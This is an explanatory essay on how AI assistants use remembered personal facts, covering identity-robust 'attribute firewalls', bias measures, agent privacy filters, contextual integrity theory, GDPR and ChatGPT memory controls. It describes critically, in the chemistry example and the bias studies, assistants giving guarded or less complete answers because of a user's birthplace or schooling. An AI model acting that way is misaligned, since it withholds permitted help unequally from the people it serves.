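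Anthropic's equivalent of the Model Spec is Claude's constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts the two because the constitution emphasizes character and virtue over rules of action. Good character might cover cases that rule writers didn't foresee, but a user would find it harder to show that a company had broken a commitment to character than a rule. The easiest of Anthropic's commitments to check is its default limit on what Claude stores, which covers ethnicity and religion but not Maryam's schooling or second language.

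### How an attribute firewall works

OpenAI's rules depend on the model to leave irrelevant facts unused. An attribute firewall removes selected facts about the user before the model produces the substance of its answer, so the model has less to ignore. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, describe such a design, which they call identity-robust generation. (Their team, from New York University and Adobe Research, is not the one whose annotators compared generic and personalized answers.)

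To find out why a user's identity changes a model's answers, researchers gave Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They told it who was asking in a short sentence such as "I am a senior citizen." Accuracy differed by up to 3.8% between identities. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and predicts whether an answer is true or false. The probe was right 86–87% of the time for every identity. Apparently, the sentence about identity changed what the model wrote but had little effect on how well its internal activity distinguished true answers from false ones. If so, developers can withhold the sentence from the model instead of retraining it. However, the evidence comes from one model and one test.

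The firewall has three stages. Suppose a user mentions being a high school student and asks which countries in Europe use the euro. In the first stage, a small program that finds names and categories in text picks out "high school". The researchers chose these categories in advance, and they include age, region, race and education level. A language model then checks whether removing the term would change the information needed to answer the question. Here it would not, so the model marks the term for removal.

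In the second stage, a language model rewrites the question as "Which European countries use the euro as their official currency?" It sometimes deletes a clause and sometimes substitutes a neutral word such as "individual". The answering model sees only the rewritten question, so a stated education level can't affect its answer. The rewrite keeps terms that the question needs. When a high school student asks about the sign of the covenant for Jewish males, the firewall removes the mention of the student and keeps "Jewish males".

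In the optional third stage, a model receives the neutral answer and the user's identity, and may adjust only the presentation, such as the tone or reading level. A further step checks whether the meaning has changed. If it has, the user gets the neutral answer. A direct request about form, such as for bullet points, passes through all three stages because the firewall does not treat it as part of the user's identity.

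The researchers' illustration shows how difficult the last check is. The neutral answer begins with "Twenty European Union countries". The student's version leaves out the number and says, as an easy way to remember the answer, that "most Western and Central European countries use the euro". A student who relies on this shortcut might wrongly include Poland or Czechia, but the diagram still marks the meaning as preserved. This is only an illustration, but Maryam's answer could lose a rare side effect in the same way.

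### Measuring how far answers vary

To find out how well the firewall works, Zhang and colleagues use a measure called personalization bias, which they took from Vijjini and colleagues (2025). A model takes the same test once for each identity. If I is the set of identities, sᵢ is the score for identity i, and s̄ is the average of all the scores, then

PB = (1/|I|) Σ |sᵢ − s̄|

where the sum runs over every identity in I. Personalization bias is thus the average distance between each identity's score and the overall average. Suppose a model answers 82% of questions correctly for users with a doctorate, 80% for college graduates and 75% for people who finished only high school. The average is 79, the distances from it are 3, 1 and 4, and the bias is 8/3, or 2.67 percentage points.

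A model that answered only 40% of questions correctly for each of these groups would have a bias of zero. A company could also reach zero by making the answers for people with doctorates worse. The measure therefore needs a baseline, and the obvious one is the model's score without being told who is asking. The euro example also shows that giving everyone the same answer is not enough. Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026, so the firewall would now give everyone the outdated answer "twenty".

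An average over many groups can also hide that one group does much worse. If 17 groups score 80 and an 18th scores 71, the bias is only 0.94, although users in the last group get nine more wrong answers per hundred questions than the others.

### What the firewall achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested 18 identities from six categories: education, religion, race, career, age and gender. They did not test country of birth or first language. They ran four tests on three open models, Llama 3.3, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, with and without the first two stages of the firewall. For Llama, they also compared the results with the firewall to the results for questions that contained no identity.

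| Test | What it measures | Cut in bias, three models | Llama's score, no identity given | Llama's score, identity given and firewall on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Choosing a true answer over a plausible false one | 77% | 80.3 | 80.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Hard knowledge questions with ten options | 89% | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| AmbigQA | Finding and answering every reading of an ambiguous question | 73% | 25.7 | 26.0 |
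| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | 45% | 93.9 | 94.1 |

The paper published at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics reports an average reduction of 66.3%, while an earlier preprint by Zhang and colleagues reported 77.4%. The preprint used a different safety test, on which the firewall did better, with a 57% reduction, but the figures for the other three tests are the same in both versions. A simple average of the four reductions is 74% for the preprint and 71% for the published paper, so most of the drop in the reported average probably comes from a change in how they calculated it.

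The 89% reduction on MMLU-Pro depends heavily on gpt-oss, whose bias fell from 4.48 to 0.25 points. The reductions for Llama and Qwen3 were about 49% and 60%. Apart from that gpt-oss result, the biases were already fairly small, between 0.34 and 1.50 points. The firewall removed a large share of a modest average difference, though such an average can still include a serious loss for one group.

Llama's scores with the firewall were within 0.3 points of the baseline on three tests and one point below it on MMLU-Pro, so the researchers did not equalize the answers by making them much worse. They did not publish the same comparison for gpt-oss or Qwen3, so those models' scores became more equal but may also have fallen overall.

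A simpler method is to instruct the model not to assume or use anything about the user's identity. This reduced bias by only 11% on TruthfulQA and 10% on AmbigQA, and it increased gpt-oss's bias on Do-Not-Answer from 0.84 to 1.48. Wang and colleagues had instructed their models to consider whether they needed a user's profile, and that also only partly worked.

Zhang and colleagues also tested three phrases from real chats, again with Llama and TruthfulQA. "I was born in 1985" changed the model's accuracy by about two points, although hardly any of the test's questions could depend on a year of birth. The firewall reduced the change to 0.08 points. The simple instruction did slightly better, at 0.05, but it did worse for "As a father", where it left a change of 0.30 points, compared with 0.17 for the firewall.

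The tests of combined identities are closer to Maryam's case because she has several attributes. For descriptions such as "An African high school student", the firewall reduced Qwen3's bias on TruthfulQA from 0.71 to 0.17. On three of the four tests, Qwen3's bias was lower with combined identities than with single ones, which gives little support to the researchers' suggestion that combined identities can increase bias. But they tested only four combinations, so the two sets of figures are not really comparable.

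The researchers tested the optional third stage more narrowly. They adapted answers for a high school student and for someone with a doctorate, and compared the results using a standard formula that estimates how many years of schooling a text requires. Bias rose on TruthfulQA and AmbigQA when they simply asked the model to suit its style to the user. When the adaptation started from the neutral answer and included the check on meaning, bias stayed low and the reading levels still differed. They call the adaptation substantial, but the scale on their chart runs only to about 0.6 of a school year, which is small for answers meant for a teenager and someone with a PhD. It remains uncertain whether the check would hold if the simplification were large enough to help Maryam.

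### Filters that guard what an agent passes on

Engineers had already built filters for personal facts, but these limit what an AI agent can tell other people and companies when it has to share information about its user, for example to book a restaurant or a doctor's appointment. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024) uses two language models. One of them, the minimizer, sees the user's profile and the task, but nothing that the restaurant or clinic has written. It decides field by field which items are appropriate for the task and passes those on unchanged. The other model conducts the conversation and has access only to those items from the profile. If the clinic needs something else, the agent asks the user, who can approve it.

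Each item in this design either passes or does not. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, argue that this is too crude because, in practice, emails and documents mix necessary details with private ones, and an agent may need some private information, such as spending patterns, to plan well. Their filter can pass on a less precise version of a fact. A home address becomes "departing from the Paris area", and an exact age becomes "adult". In travel planning, the filter blocks the user's spending history but lets through a budget as a range. A language model writes the rules for each field from example conversations, and they range from 54 lines for insurance to 203 for real estate.

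Both designs protect a user from outsiders who might learn too much about her, whereas an attribute firewall protects her from getting a worse answer from her own assistant, which may already know everything about her. Making facts less precise helps much less to prevent worse answers. A filter could turn "left school at fifteen" into "did not go to university" and "born in Iran" into "born abroad". This would make Maryam harder to identify, but if the model writes less detailed answers for people without a degree, she would still get a less detailed answer. To guarantee her the same answer as her neighbor, the filter would need a description broad enough to fit them both, which amounts to removing the fact.

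### Clues that the firewall misses

In these tests, users had stated their identities. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that writing style, earlier conversation and expressed preferences can also lead a model to make assumptions about a user, and leave this to future work. If Maryam writes "I am from Iran, how vaccine is working?", the firewall may remove the country but has no instruction to correct the grammar. Her account name or an earlier question about Persian New Year could also suggest where she comes from. The model might then use a guess in place of the fact she stated. The guess is more likely to be wrong, and she can't correct it on any settings page.

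Memory makes identity harder to filter out. In the main tests, a single short sentence described the user's identity, but ChatGPT's memory may combine Maryam's schooling, her mother and her evening classes in one paragraph. A firewall would have to filter that paragraph as well as her question, and nobody has shown that identity-robust generation can do this.

Supporters of blindness can reply that partial blindness is better than none. An examiner may occasionally recognize a student's handwriting, but that is no reason to put the names back on the scripts. Supporters can also propose rewriting every question in standard English before the model answers, to close some of the gaps. This might help Maryam if her mistakes affect the model's answer, but the rewriting model could change her meaning, and the answering model would never receive her original question. Rewriting would also erase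 the spelling "colour", which was the only sign of which ball the user meant in the football example.

The better reply is that a company should test answers as well as filter questions. With the firewall on, a tester can send the same question in Maryam's English and in her neighbor's and check whether the answers differ. If they do, the firewall does not meet the view's requirement, even if it removed every term on its list. A filter that treats every message alike can still leave second-language speakers with worse answers, which lawyers would call indirect discrimination.

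### Deciding which facts belong to the question

A firewall that filters out irrelevant facts about the user still needs a model to read a fact such as "left school at fifteen" and judge whether it matters. That model may have the same biases as the one that writes the answer. Judging relevance also makes the rule less simple, and the rule seemed attractive because it was simple.

Zhang and colleagues checked 500 rewritten questions by hand and agreed with 494 of them (98.8%). The firewall can err by keeping a detail that is irrelevant or by removing one that matters. It kept "full-time worker" when someone with that job asked whether Americans had been working longer hours, presumably because the job and the question were both about work. It also removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair, although the question makes little sense without the word. All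 500 questions came from TruthfulQA, where the asker's identity rarely matters, so a much cruder filter that deleted every sentence beginning "I am" might have done nearly as well. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the firewall would handle questions on health, law or money.

Work on the agent filters suggests that such judgments can be consistent but unreasonable. Bagdasarian and colleagues used Gemini Ultra to judge whether an agent should share each of 26 personal facts in eight situations, and repeated the test 25 times. Only one of the 208 judgments varied. For a flu vaccination booking, the model rejected sharing the family's medical history with the pharmacist in 23 runs and approved it in two. But it approved sharing vacation preferences for a job interview, on the grounds that the employer might need certainty when scheduling shifts.

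One argument for the firewall is that a relevance judgment is much easier to inspect than a finished answer. It is a yes or no about one term in one question, which a company can record. An auditor could compare how often the firewall kept "Muslim" and "Christian" in otherwise identical questions. No comparable record exists when a user's religion influences the emphasis of a model's long answer.

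Removing a relevant fact can do serious harm. If the woman who takes the contraceptive pill asks about St John's wort and the firewall removes her mention of the pill as irrelevant, the answer may list the interaction far down or leave it out. A fixed list of forbidden attributes would carry a similar risk. In the study with Gemini Ultra, ethnicity was among six facts that the model never classified as appropriate to share, even with a doctor's office, although ancestry can affect the risk of inherited blood disorders such as thalassemia.

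Supporters can answer that the pill is part of her question, since she wants to know whether the remedy is safe for her, so the firewall should have kept it. Zhang and colleagues limit their method in a similar way. They exclude opinions and recommendations, for which identity may be necessary, and the first stage of their method is meant to preserve facts that change the right answer. This reply defends the principle, but the woman still depends on the software to apply it correctly.

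An assistant that isn't given facts about the user can also ask for them. AirGapAgent goes back to the user when it lacks a fact, and an assistant could similarly ask everyone with a question about St John's wort whether they take any medicines. This would treat all users alike and still warn women on the pill, including those an assistant relying on memory would have missed because they had never mentioned it. The drawback is an extra message before the answer, which people may accept for a question about medicines but would soon resent if it came with every request.

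## The view that it depends on the context in which the fact was shared

Maryam mentioned her schooling when she wanted to find an evening class, and mentioned Iran when she wanted help with a letter to her mother. She might reasonably feel that neither purpose has anything to do with explaining vaccines. She would probably not mind if the assistant remembered her schooling when she looked for a second class. On this view, a list of permitted facts is of little use. It matters more where the user shared a fact, on what terms, and whether a new use respects those terms.

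The best-developed account of this idea is contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. She published it twenty years before ChatGPT had a memory feature, so it needs some adjustment to apply to an AI assistant.

### Contexts and their norms

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, wanted to explain why people object to surveillance in public places. A theory that divides information into public and private struggles to explain this, because anyone on the street can already see the person being recorded. She proposed that each part of social life has its own norms for personal information, building on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of separate "spheres of justice". Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, describes the two kinds of norm in her article. Norms of appropriateness cover what people may ask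 or reveal, and norms of distribution cover where the information may go afterwards. For example, a doctor may ask a patient how much she drinks, but a shop assistant may not. The doctor may then tell a specialist, but not the patient's boss.

Nissenbaum's 2010 book *Privacy in Context* gives the theory a more exact form. In excerpts on the website of Internet2, which runs a computer network for US universities, she defines a context as a structured social setting with its own activities, roles, norms and values. Health care, for instance, has doctors and patients, examinations and prescriptions, a norm of confidentiality, and the aim of preventing and curing disease. A norm about information in such a setting has five parameters:

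- the sender, who passes the information on
- the recipient, who gets it
- the subject, whom it is about
- the type of information, such as a diagnosis or a salary
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which it passes

People may share information in confidence, in return for similar information, because the recipient needs it, because the law requires it, or for money. The subject's consent is one of many such transmission principles, so the theory doesn't depend only on whether Maryam agreed.

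A change in any one parameter can matter. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, argues that street cameras remove reciprocity, because people can look back at a passer-by but not at whoever is watching the recording. This is her reply to defenders of the cameras, who argue that passers-by could see the same people anyway.

### Judging a new practice

The book gives a nine-step procedure for judging a new practice. Kumar (2024) points out in a guide for qualitative researchers that the first five steps are descriptive. The analyst describes the flow of information, identifies the context, the people involved and the transmission principles, and then looks for departures from existing norms. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, list three possible results of this comparison. If the flow conforms to the norms,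 the analysis ends. If it breaches a norm or no norm covers it (a "lacuna"), the analyst has to evaluate it.

A breach of a context's norms is only a prima facie violation, so the old norm is presumed right until someone shows that the new practice is morally better. Nissenbaum's 2019 article divides this evaluation into three layers: first who gains and who loses, then how the practice affects values such as fairness and freedom, and finally whether it serves the purposes of the context.

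Nissenbaum considers the third layer the theory's distinctive contribution. When a doctor reports an infectious disease to the health authorities, the report departs from patient confidentiality. She accepts it because it serves health care's own aim of containing disease, not because other people's interests outweigh the patient's. Giving medical records to employers would not serve health care's aims, because patients who feared it might lie to their doctors or stay away, harming their own health and other people's.

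By the same reasoning, using a fact can improve one answer but make later ones worse, because the user may start to share less. Suppose Maryam finds out that a remark about evening classes changed how her assistant explains medicine. She may stop mentioning her schooling and then get worse advice about classes, even if the vaccine answer was excellent.

### Why an assistant strains the theory

Under the five parameters, Maryam is both the subject, since the fact is about her, and the sender, since she typed it. The recipient is the assistant, or the company behind it. The information is the age at which she left school, which she shared to get help finding a class. That flow took place weeks ago, and there was nothing wrong with it. When she asks about vaccines, the assistant uses the fact again, but nobody learns anything new about her.

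Nissenbaum defines a flow as information passing from one party to another, and Nissenbaum (2007) describes the theory as an account of privacy "in terms of the transfer of personal information". If nothing passes between parties, there is no flow to judge. The theory can explain what would be wrong with emailing Maryam's school history to her pharmacist, but as it stands, it can't explain what is wrong with giving her a less detailed account of side effects because of that history.

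The gap seldom mattered while different people did different jobs. An adviser on evening classes and a nurse who gives vaccinations usually work in different buildings, so someone has to pass on what the adviser was told before the nurse can misuse it. An assistant does both jobs with one memory, so it can misuse a fact without anyone passing it on.

In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, Nissenbaum (2015) examined the Obama White House's 2012 proposal that companies should respect the context in which people provide data. She considered four meanings of "context": a technology platform, a business model, an industry, and a social domain such as health or education. She argued that the proposal would change something only if "context" meant a social domain. If a business model defines the context, the company that chose the model also chooses the norms. On her reading, a chatbot, like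 a telephone, is not itself a context, because people use it for health, schooling, work and family, each of which has its own norms. A company might respond that its assistant is the context, so that whatever a user tells it stays in context, but this relies on a kind of reading Nissenbaum rejected.

### Two ways to repair it

One repair is to treat each kind of conversation as its own context. The assistant acts as an education adviser when Maryam asks about classes and as a health adviser when she asks about vaccines. Nissenbaum identifies senders and recipients by their roles, so these can count as two actors even though one program fills both roles. Carrying information about Maryam's schooling from one conversation into the other is then a flow, and the nine steps apply to it.

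People already expect one another to use a fact only in the context in which it was shared. Suppose the pharmacist in a small town also enrolls students for the evening college. He can't forget what Maryam wrote on her enrollment form, but she would be surprised if he let it affect what he told her at the pharmacy counter.

The repair requires somebody to sort conversations into contexts, and many don't fit neatly into one. A letter to Maryam's mother about her mother's diabetes belongs to both family life and health care. A company could define the contexts so broadly that facts would rarely move from one to another. The repair also misses harm within a single context. If Maryam had mentioned her schooling while asking about her blood pressure, the assistant could use that fact to answer the vaccine question, since both concern health care. The comparison might then find nothing wrong, even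 if the answer left out a side effect.

The view also does not deal well with clues in the question itself, such as Maryam's spelling, which come from no earlier conversation. Nissenbaum's 2019 article helps a little. She discusses the US retailer Target, which worked out from purchases which customers were pregnant, and argues that permission to hold the purchase records did not settle whether Target could hold the conclusion. By the same argument, a guess about Maryam's schooling is a new type of information with its own norms, even though she sent the misspelled question willingly. But the guess still reaches only the assistant.

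The other repair keeps the theory of flows and adds a norm of use. Anupam Datta, who worked with Nissenbaum on a formal version of the theory, urged her to add use as a sixth parameter, because US privacy rules for health and finance often refer to it. In 2019 Nissenbaum wrote that she was "increasingly persuaded". She was thinking of company takeovers, in which a firm that is not allowed to receive certain data buys the firm that holds them. An assistant's maker is in a similar position, since it already has the data it wants to use.

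Norms of use exist outside computing. A juror who has heard inadmissible evidence must disregard it, and a teacher who knows that a pupil's parents are divorcing should not let that affect the pupil's grade. In both cases the person has the fact legitimately but must keep it out of one judgment. Unlike treating conversations as separate contexts, norms of use can therefore cover facts from the same conversation and guesses based on a user's spelling.

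It is harder to enforce, however, because a log can show that a fact moved from one part of memory to another, but showing that the fact changed the answer requires a comparison, such as swapping Iran for Norway and asking again. Vague wording could also create a loophole. In the debate over the White House proposal, AT&T wanted companies to be able to describe their use of data in broad categories such as "for marketing purposes". An assistant's maker could write "to improve your answers", which would permit nearly everything. A useful norm has to specify which parts of an answer a fact may affect, and people who disagree about what a good answer contains will disagree about that too.

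### Three questions from Maryam

The verdicts below are this reference's own application of Nissenbaum's method. She has published none on cases like these and might decide them differently. The table uses the first repair to fill in the sender and the recipient, because without it both entries would be the same in every column.

| | Visa question | Chemistry question | Medical result |
|---|---|---|---|
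| Subject | Maryam | Maryam | Maryam |
| Sender | Assistant as letter-writer | Assistant as letter-writer | Assistant as education adviser |
| Recipient | Assistant as travel adviser | Assistant as chemistry tutor | Assistant as health adviser |
| Type of information | Country of birth | Country of birth | Age at leaving school |
| Transmission principle | Carried over unasked; she gave it for help with a letter | Carried over unasked; she gave it for help with a letter | Carried over unasked; she gave it to find a class |
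| Existing norm | Clients give advisers this information themselves | Tutors explain the subject the same way wherever a student was born | Doctors adapt their wording to what the patient tells them |
| Verdict | Use it openly, to ask about nationality | Ignore it | Wording only, and preferably ask her first |

**Visa.** Maryam asks whether she needs a visa for a trip abroad. Travel advisers routinely need to know where a client comes from, but they get this from the client, who knows why they are asking. Here the assistant would be taking the fact from a letter to her mother, so using it is a prima facie violation. The evaluation still favors using it, because some countries that waive visas for a particular passport make an exception for holders who are also Iranian citizens, and Maryam could lose her trip if the assistant overlooks this. Using the fact also serves the purpose of the context,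 which is to give accurate advice about entry rules.

But visa rules mostly depend on citizenship, and a birthplace is only a clue to that. The assistant should ask whether she has Iranian citizenship, and explain why it is asking, instead of assuming that she does. If it then puts "Iranian" into a web search, another company receives the fact. This is an ordinary flow of information, and the theory applies to it without modification.

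Suppose Maryam asks a chemistry question about why farmers use ammonium nitrate. If the assistant remembers that she was born in Iran, it might add an example from Iranian farming, which would do little harm. But it might also give a guarded answer, because ammonium nitrate can be used in explosives as well as fertilizer. Her birthplace would then deprive her of an explanation that her neighbor gets. That is unfair to her and defeats the purpose of teaching, so the assistant should ignore where she was born.

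Chemistry teachers often know where their students were born, and nobody objects to that. But it would be wrong for a teacher to let that fact change an explanation. A norm of use covers this case directly. Under the first repair, we would have to say that the fact had reached the wrong recipient, which sounds less natural.

**Medical result.** Maryam pastes in a blood test that shows low iron and asks what it means. Good doctors fit their explanations to the patient, but they generally do it by talking to her, not by looking up when she left school. Using her schooling is therefore again a prima facie violation, and the evaluation is mixed. Plain words may help her understand the result and act on it, which is one of the purposes of health care. They may also be condescending, since someone who left school at fifteen may have been reading about her own anemia for twenty years. And if the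 assistant simplifies by leaving out a possible cause, she has no way of noticing.

So her schooling may affect the choice of words, but the answer should still include the causes, the risks and the advice on when to see a doctor. Asking her how much detail she wants would be better still, because the age at which she left school is a poor guide to what she knows about iron. The first repair alone doesn't allow for this distinction between wording and content, because it can only let her schooling into the health conversation or keep it out. One could add the transmission principle "for wording only", but that is in effect a norm of use.

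### An assistant that fills in forms

Engineers have built assistants that apply contextual integrity, though to control what the assistant discloses to others. *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 2024), a Google study, describes one that fills in online forms. For each field, a supervising model writes an "information flow card" that lists the features of the flow that matter under the theory, such as the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the purpose. It then decides whether to fill the field, leave it blank or ask the user. A second model fills in the approved fields.

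The researchers tested it on 126 invented forms for 14 situations, such as opening a bank account or registering for a work event, using invented people with 51 facts each. Eight raters judged which facts each situation required. A fact counted as necessary only if no rater disagreed, but where the researchers found a relevant law, they followed it instead of the raters' judgment. "Leakage" is the share of fields that the assistant filled in when it should have left them blank. "Utility" is the share that it filled in correctly among those it should have filled in.

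| Design, using Gemini Ultra | Leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| One model, told to withhold what is inappropriate | 21% | 79% |
| Separate supervisor that answers yes or no | 3% | 82% |
| Separate supervisor that writes a flow card | 1% | 86% |

Most of the fall in leakage came from giving the decision to a separate model, though the theory may also have helped the models reason. The flow card added a small improvement, but its effect was mixed with the smaller Gemini Pro. With the card, that model's leakage was 4% and its utility 72%, compared with 1% and 66% with the plain supervisor.

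In all of these tests, the recipient was an outsider, such as a bank or an employer, and none covered how an assistant uses facts in its own answers. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues write that the theory concerns widely accepted norms, and that personalization may require going beyond it. Later tests such as CIMemories examine assistants with memory, but they also concentrate on what a model reveals.

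In *Position*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue that machine-learning researchers apply the theory too loosely. They reviewed nine works on language models, including the form-filling assistant and AirGapAgent, the design that withholds irrelevant facts from third parties. Seven of the nine specified all five parameters, but eight replaced the theory's idea of privacy with another, such as sharing as little data as possible, and none used the evaluative part of the method.

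All nine also relied on substitutes for norms, usually laws or people's stated preferences. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate her privacy. Patients may also dislike the rule that doctors must report certain diseases, even though it serves public health. The form-filling study used both substitutes, although the researchers asked their raters to judge what people in general would expect, not what they themselves preferred.

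Shvartzshnaider and Duddu seem too harsh on one point, when they write that the form-filling study did not account for the effect of rewording a prompt. The study's researchers reworded every form's title and description, and found that the supervisor with the flow card varied least. They also tried different phrasings of the privacy requirements in the models' instructions.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu ask researchers to describe these systems as inspired by contextual integrity, not as preserving privacy in the theory's sense, but they don't dismiss the systems as useless. The verdicts on Maryam's three questions deserve similar caution. They include an evaluation, but they rest on assumptions about what people expect in clinics and classrooms, not on a study of those expectations.

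### Whose norms count

Norms about what a doctor may repeat developed over centuries, but people have had only a few years to form expectations of a program that gives medical advice, teaches chemistry and helps with family letters. Nissenbaum's defenders can answer that the older norms still apply. In an essay on online privacy, she called for norms specific to each context to govern what websites may collect and share. Where no norm fits, the analyst can go straight to the evaluation, which Nissenbaum argues in a 2019 article does not require an older practice for comparison.

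The answer keeps the theory usable, but it leaves most of the decision to the evaluation, where the theory gives less guidance. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, argues that a judge who must weigh freedom, wealth, efficiency and democracy without a ranking could defend almost any result. Comparisons with older practices don't always help either. Scholars have likened web search to a public library, which keeps its readers' borrowing confidential. Diamantis points out that his library also required his driver's license to give his son a card, so Google could use the same comparison to justify checking everybody's identity.

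The same trouble arises with an assistant. It should remember a great deal about Maryam if it resembles a family doctor, but if it resembles a reference librarian, it should answer the question and forget who asked. Nissenbaum accepts that the evaluation is "messy, uncertain, and burdensome", but defends it as an ideal worth striving for.

Norms also vary between cultures. People discuss a relative's diagnosis freely in some places and would be ashamed to in others. The theory allows for this, since Nissenbaum does not assume that every society has the same contexts. She admits that many of her examples come from the contemporary United States. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues avoided the problem by giving all their invented people a US address.

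A company with users in nearly every country has to decide whether the norms of Iran or of Maryam's present home apply to her. It could choose Iran's only by using her birthplace, the fact whose use is in question. She may also have left Iran partly because she disliked its norms. Nissenbaum accepts that norms vary from place to place, but that doesn't settle which place's norms should apply. Asking Maryam would probably be a better guide than relying on her birthplace.

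Long-standing norms may also be unjust. Suppose that doctors in some town have always told less-educated patients less about their treatment, and everyone there expects it. An assistant that did the same to Maryam would conform to the local norm. Nissenbaum favours old norms by default because she presumes that they reflect a settled compromise between many interests. She concedes that critics may call this naïve, and that practices may survive because they suit the powerful. She replies that the evaluation is as likely as any other method to expose "the tyranny of convention".

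That reply is fair if somebody carries out the evaluation. But in Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's procedure, the analysis ends if a flow conforms to existing norms, so the town's practice would go unexamined. Nissenbaum's 2019 article is more flexible because it lets an analyst map a practice and assess its moral legitimacy without first finding a breach. The article's approach is better suited to assistants, since a model trained on human writing has probably absorbed unjust conventions along with good ones.

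Diamantis also worries that a company that changes its practices in small steps may never noticeably breach a norm, because each step shifts what people expect of the next. ChatGPT's memory went from short notes to a synthesis of many conversations in a little over two years. If people come to expect that anything they tell an assistant can affect any later answer, Maryam's vaccine answer will not breach the prevailing norms, even if it lists fewer side effects than her neighbor's.

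## The view that the user should decide

A company that can't tell which country's norms apply to Maryam could let her choose. On this view, the facts about her are hers. She supplied them and has to live with any answer they make better or worse, so she should decide whether the assistant uses her schooling. Its maker may recommend a setting, but she can refuse it for reasons the maker thinks are poor, just as a patient can refuse an operation that a doctor recommends.

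The view is neutral on whether memory improves answers. Maryam may not want the assistant to use her schooling in any answer, while a man with the same background wants it to use his, and both can be right. But for the choice to be real, Maryam has to know which facts the assistant has, and the assistant has to follow her decision.

### Why one rule won't suit everyone

People want incompatible things from their assistants. In *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues asked 1,200 people in the United States in spring 2025 to write instructions telling a chatbot what to personalize. The most common request, from 22%, was not to personalize answers to work and professional questions, but 9% wanted personalization only for work. A company that applied either rule to everyone would go against the stated wishes of the other group.

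Designers may also fail to foresee which facts people regard as sensitive. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had told an assistant something and later wanted it forgotten. They sorted the facts into 15 categories. Most designers would think of health and money, but they might not think of a low opinion of oneself or a quarrel with a colleague. Sensitivity can also vary within a subject. Someone may be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in technology, but not that they are looking for another job while still employed.

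Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) found similar differences over health when they interviewed 12 disabled adults in the US for *When Disability Disclosure Travels*. One would rather have ChatGPT remember everything, provided nobody else could open the account. Another wanted nothing medical saved. A third didn't mind the assistant knowing about skin problems but might not want it to remember questions about gynecological health. A default that leaves out health, such as Claude's, suits the second person but is too strict for the first and too broad for the third. Twelve interviews can't show how common each preference is, but they do show that no single rule satisfies everyone.

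However, the claim that the facts belong to the user is weaker when those facts are also about other people. Some of the ChatGPT memories that people shared with Wang and colleagues contained information about friends and children. If Maryam's letter mentions her mother's diabetes, the assistant holds a fact about someone who never agreed to share it, and Maryam's permission doesn't obviously cover it.

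### What European law adds

The GDPR, Regulation (EU) 2016/679, makes part of this view law. Article 4(2) lists "use" as a form of processing personal data, alongside collecting, storing and disclosing it. A company therefore needs a legal basis to use Maryam's schooling in an answer, even if the fact never leaves its servers. Nissenbaum's original version of contextual integrity had trouble with this case, in which a company uses a fact without passing it on.

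Under the principle of purpose limitation in Article 5(1)(b), a company must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not later process the data in a way that is incompatible with them. If it wants to use the data for a new purpose without consent, it must consider the factors in Article 6(4), including the link between the two purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data and the possible consequences for the person.

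Maryam could argue that finding an evening class has nothing to do with explaining vaccines. The company could reply that its only purpose had always been to personalize her chats. Much then depends on how broad a purpose may be. In a 2013 opinion, written under an older directive with the same principle, the EU's data-protection authorities gave "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague. "Personalization" on its own seems open to the same objection.

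Article 9 gives some facts stronger protection. It prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. The most relevant exception here is explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the prohibition can also cover data that reveal such a characteristic indirectly, so it may cover Maryam's birth in Iran. It probably doesn't cover her schooling or her second language, although they could easily affect how much an assistant tells her about vaccines.

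A company doesn't always need consent to use ordinary facts like these. Article 6 also lets it rely on a contract with the user or on its own legitimate interests, though Article 21 gives the user a right to object if it relies on legitimate interests. If it relies on consent, Article 7(3) requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it.

Users also have rights to obtain a copy of their data (Article 15), correct it (Article 16) and, in many circumstances, have it erased (Article 17). If ChatGPT had wrongly recorded Maryam's Scottish neighbor as Iranian, the neighbor could demand a correction. The right of access has already helped Dash and colleagues find that 54% of the people in their study had special-category data in memory. But it helps users only if they suspect that a company holds something worth asking for and the copy includes it. Zaman and Hoque observed that ChatGPT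 exports no longer seem to include memory entries, which is a concern for users as well as researchers.

### The controls in ChatGPT

Most users will never file a legal request, so how much they can decide depends on the assistant's settings. OpenAI describes several controls for ChatGPT, though some vary by plan and region.

| Control | What the user can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Memory summary | Read what ChatGPT may use, correct it, and say which topics to raise and when | It is a high-level view that omits some details |
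| Sources under an answer | Open a chat, file or email that contributed, and mark it as relevant or not | The list may not show every factor |
| "Don't mention this again" | Reduce later references to a fact | The original chat, file or email remains |
| Project-only memory | Separate a project's chats from all others | Chats within the project still share information |
| Unpersonalized temporary chat | Ask a question without memories or custom instructions, and create no new memories | The user must choose it before starting |

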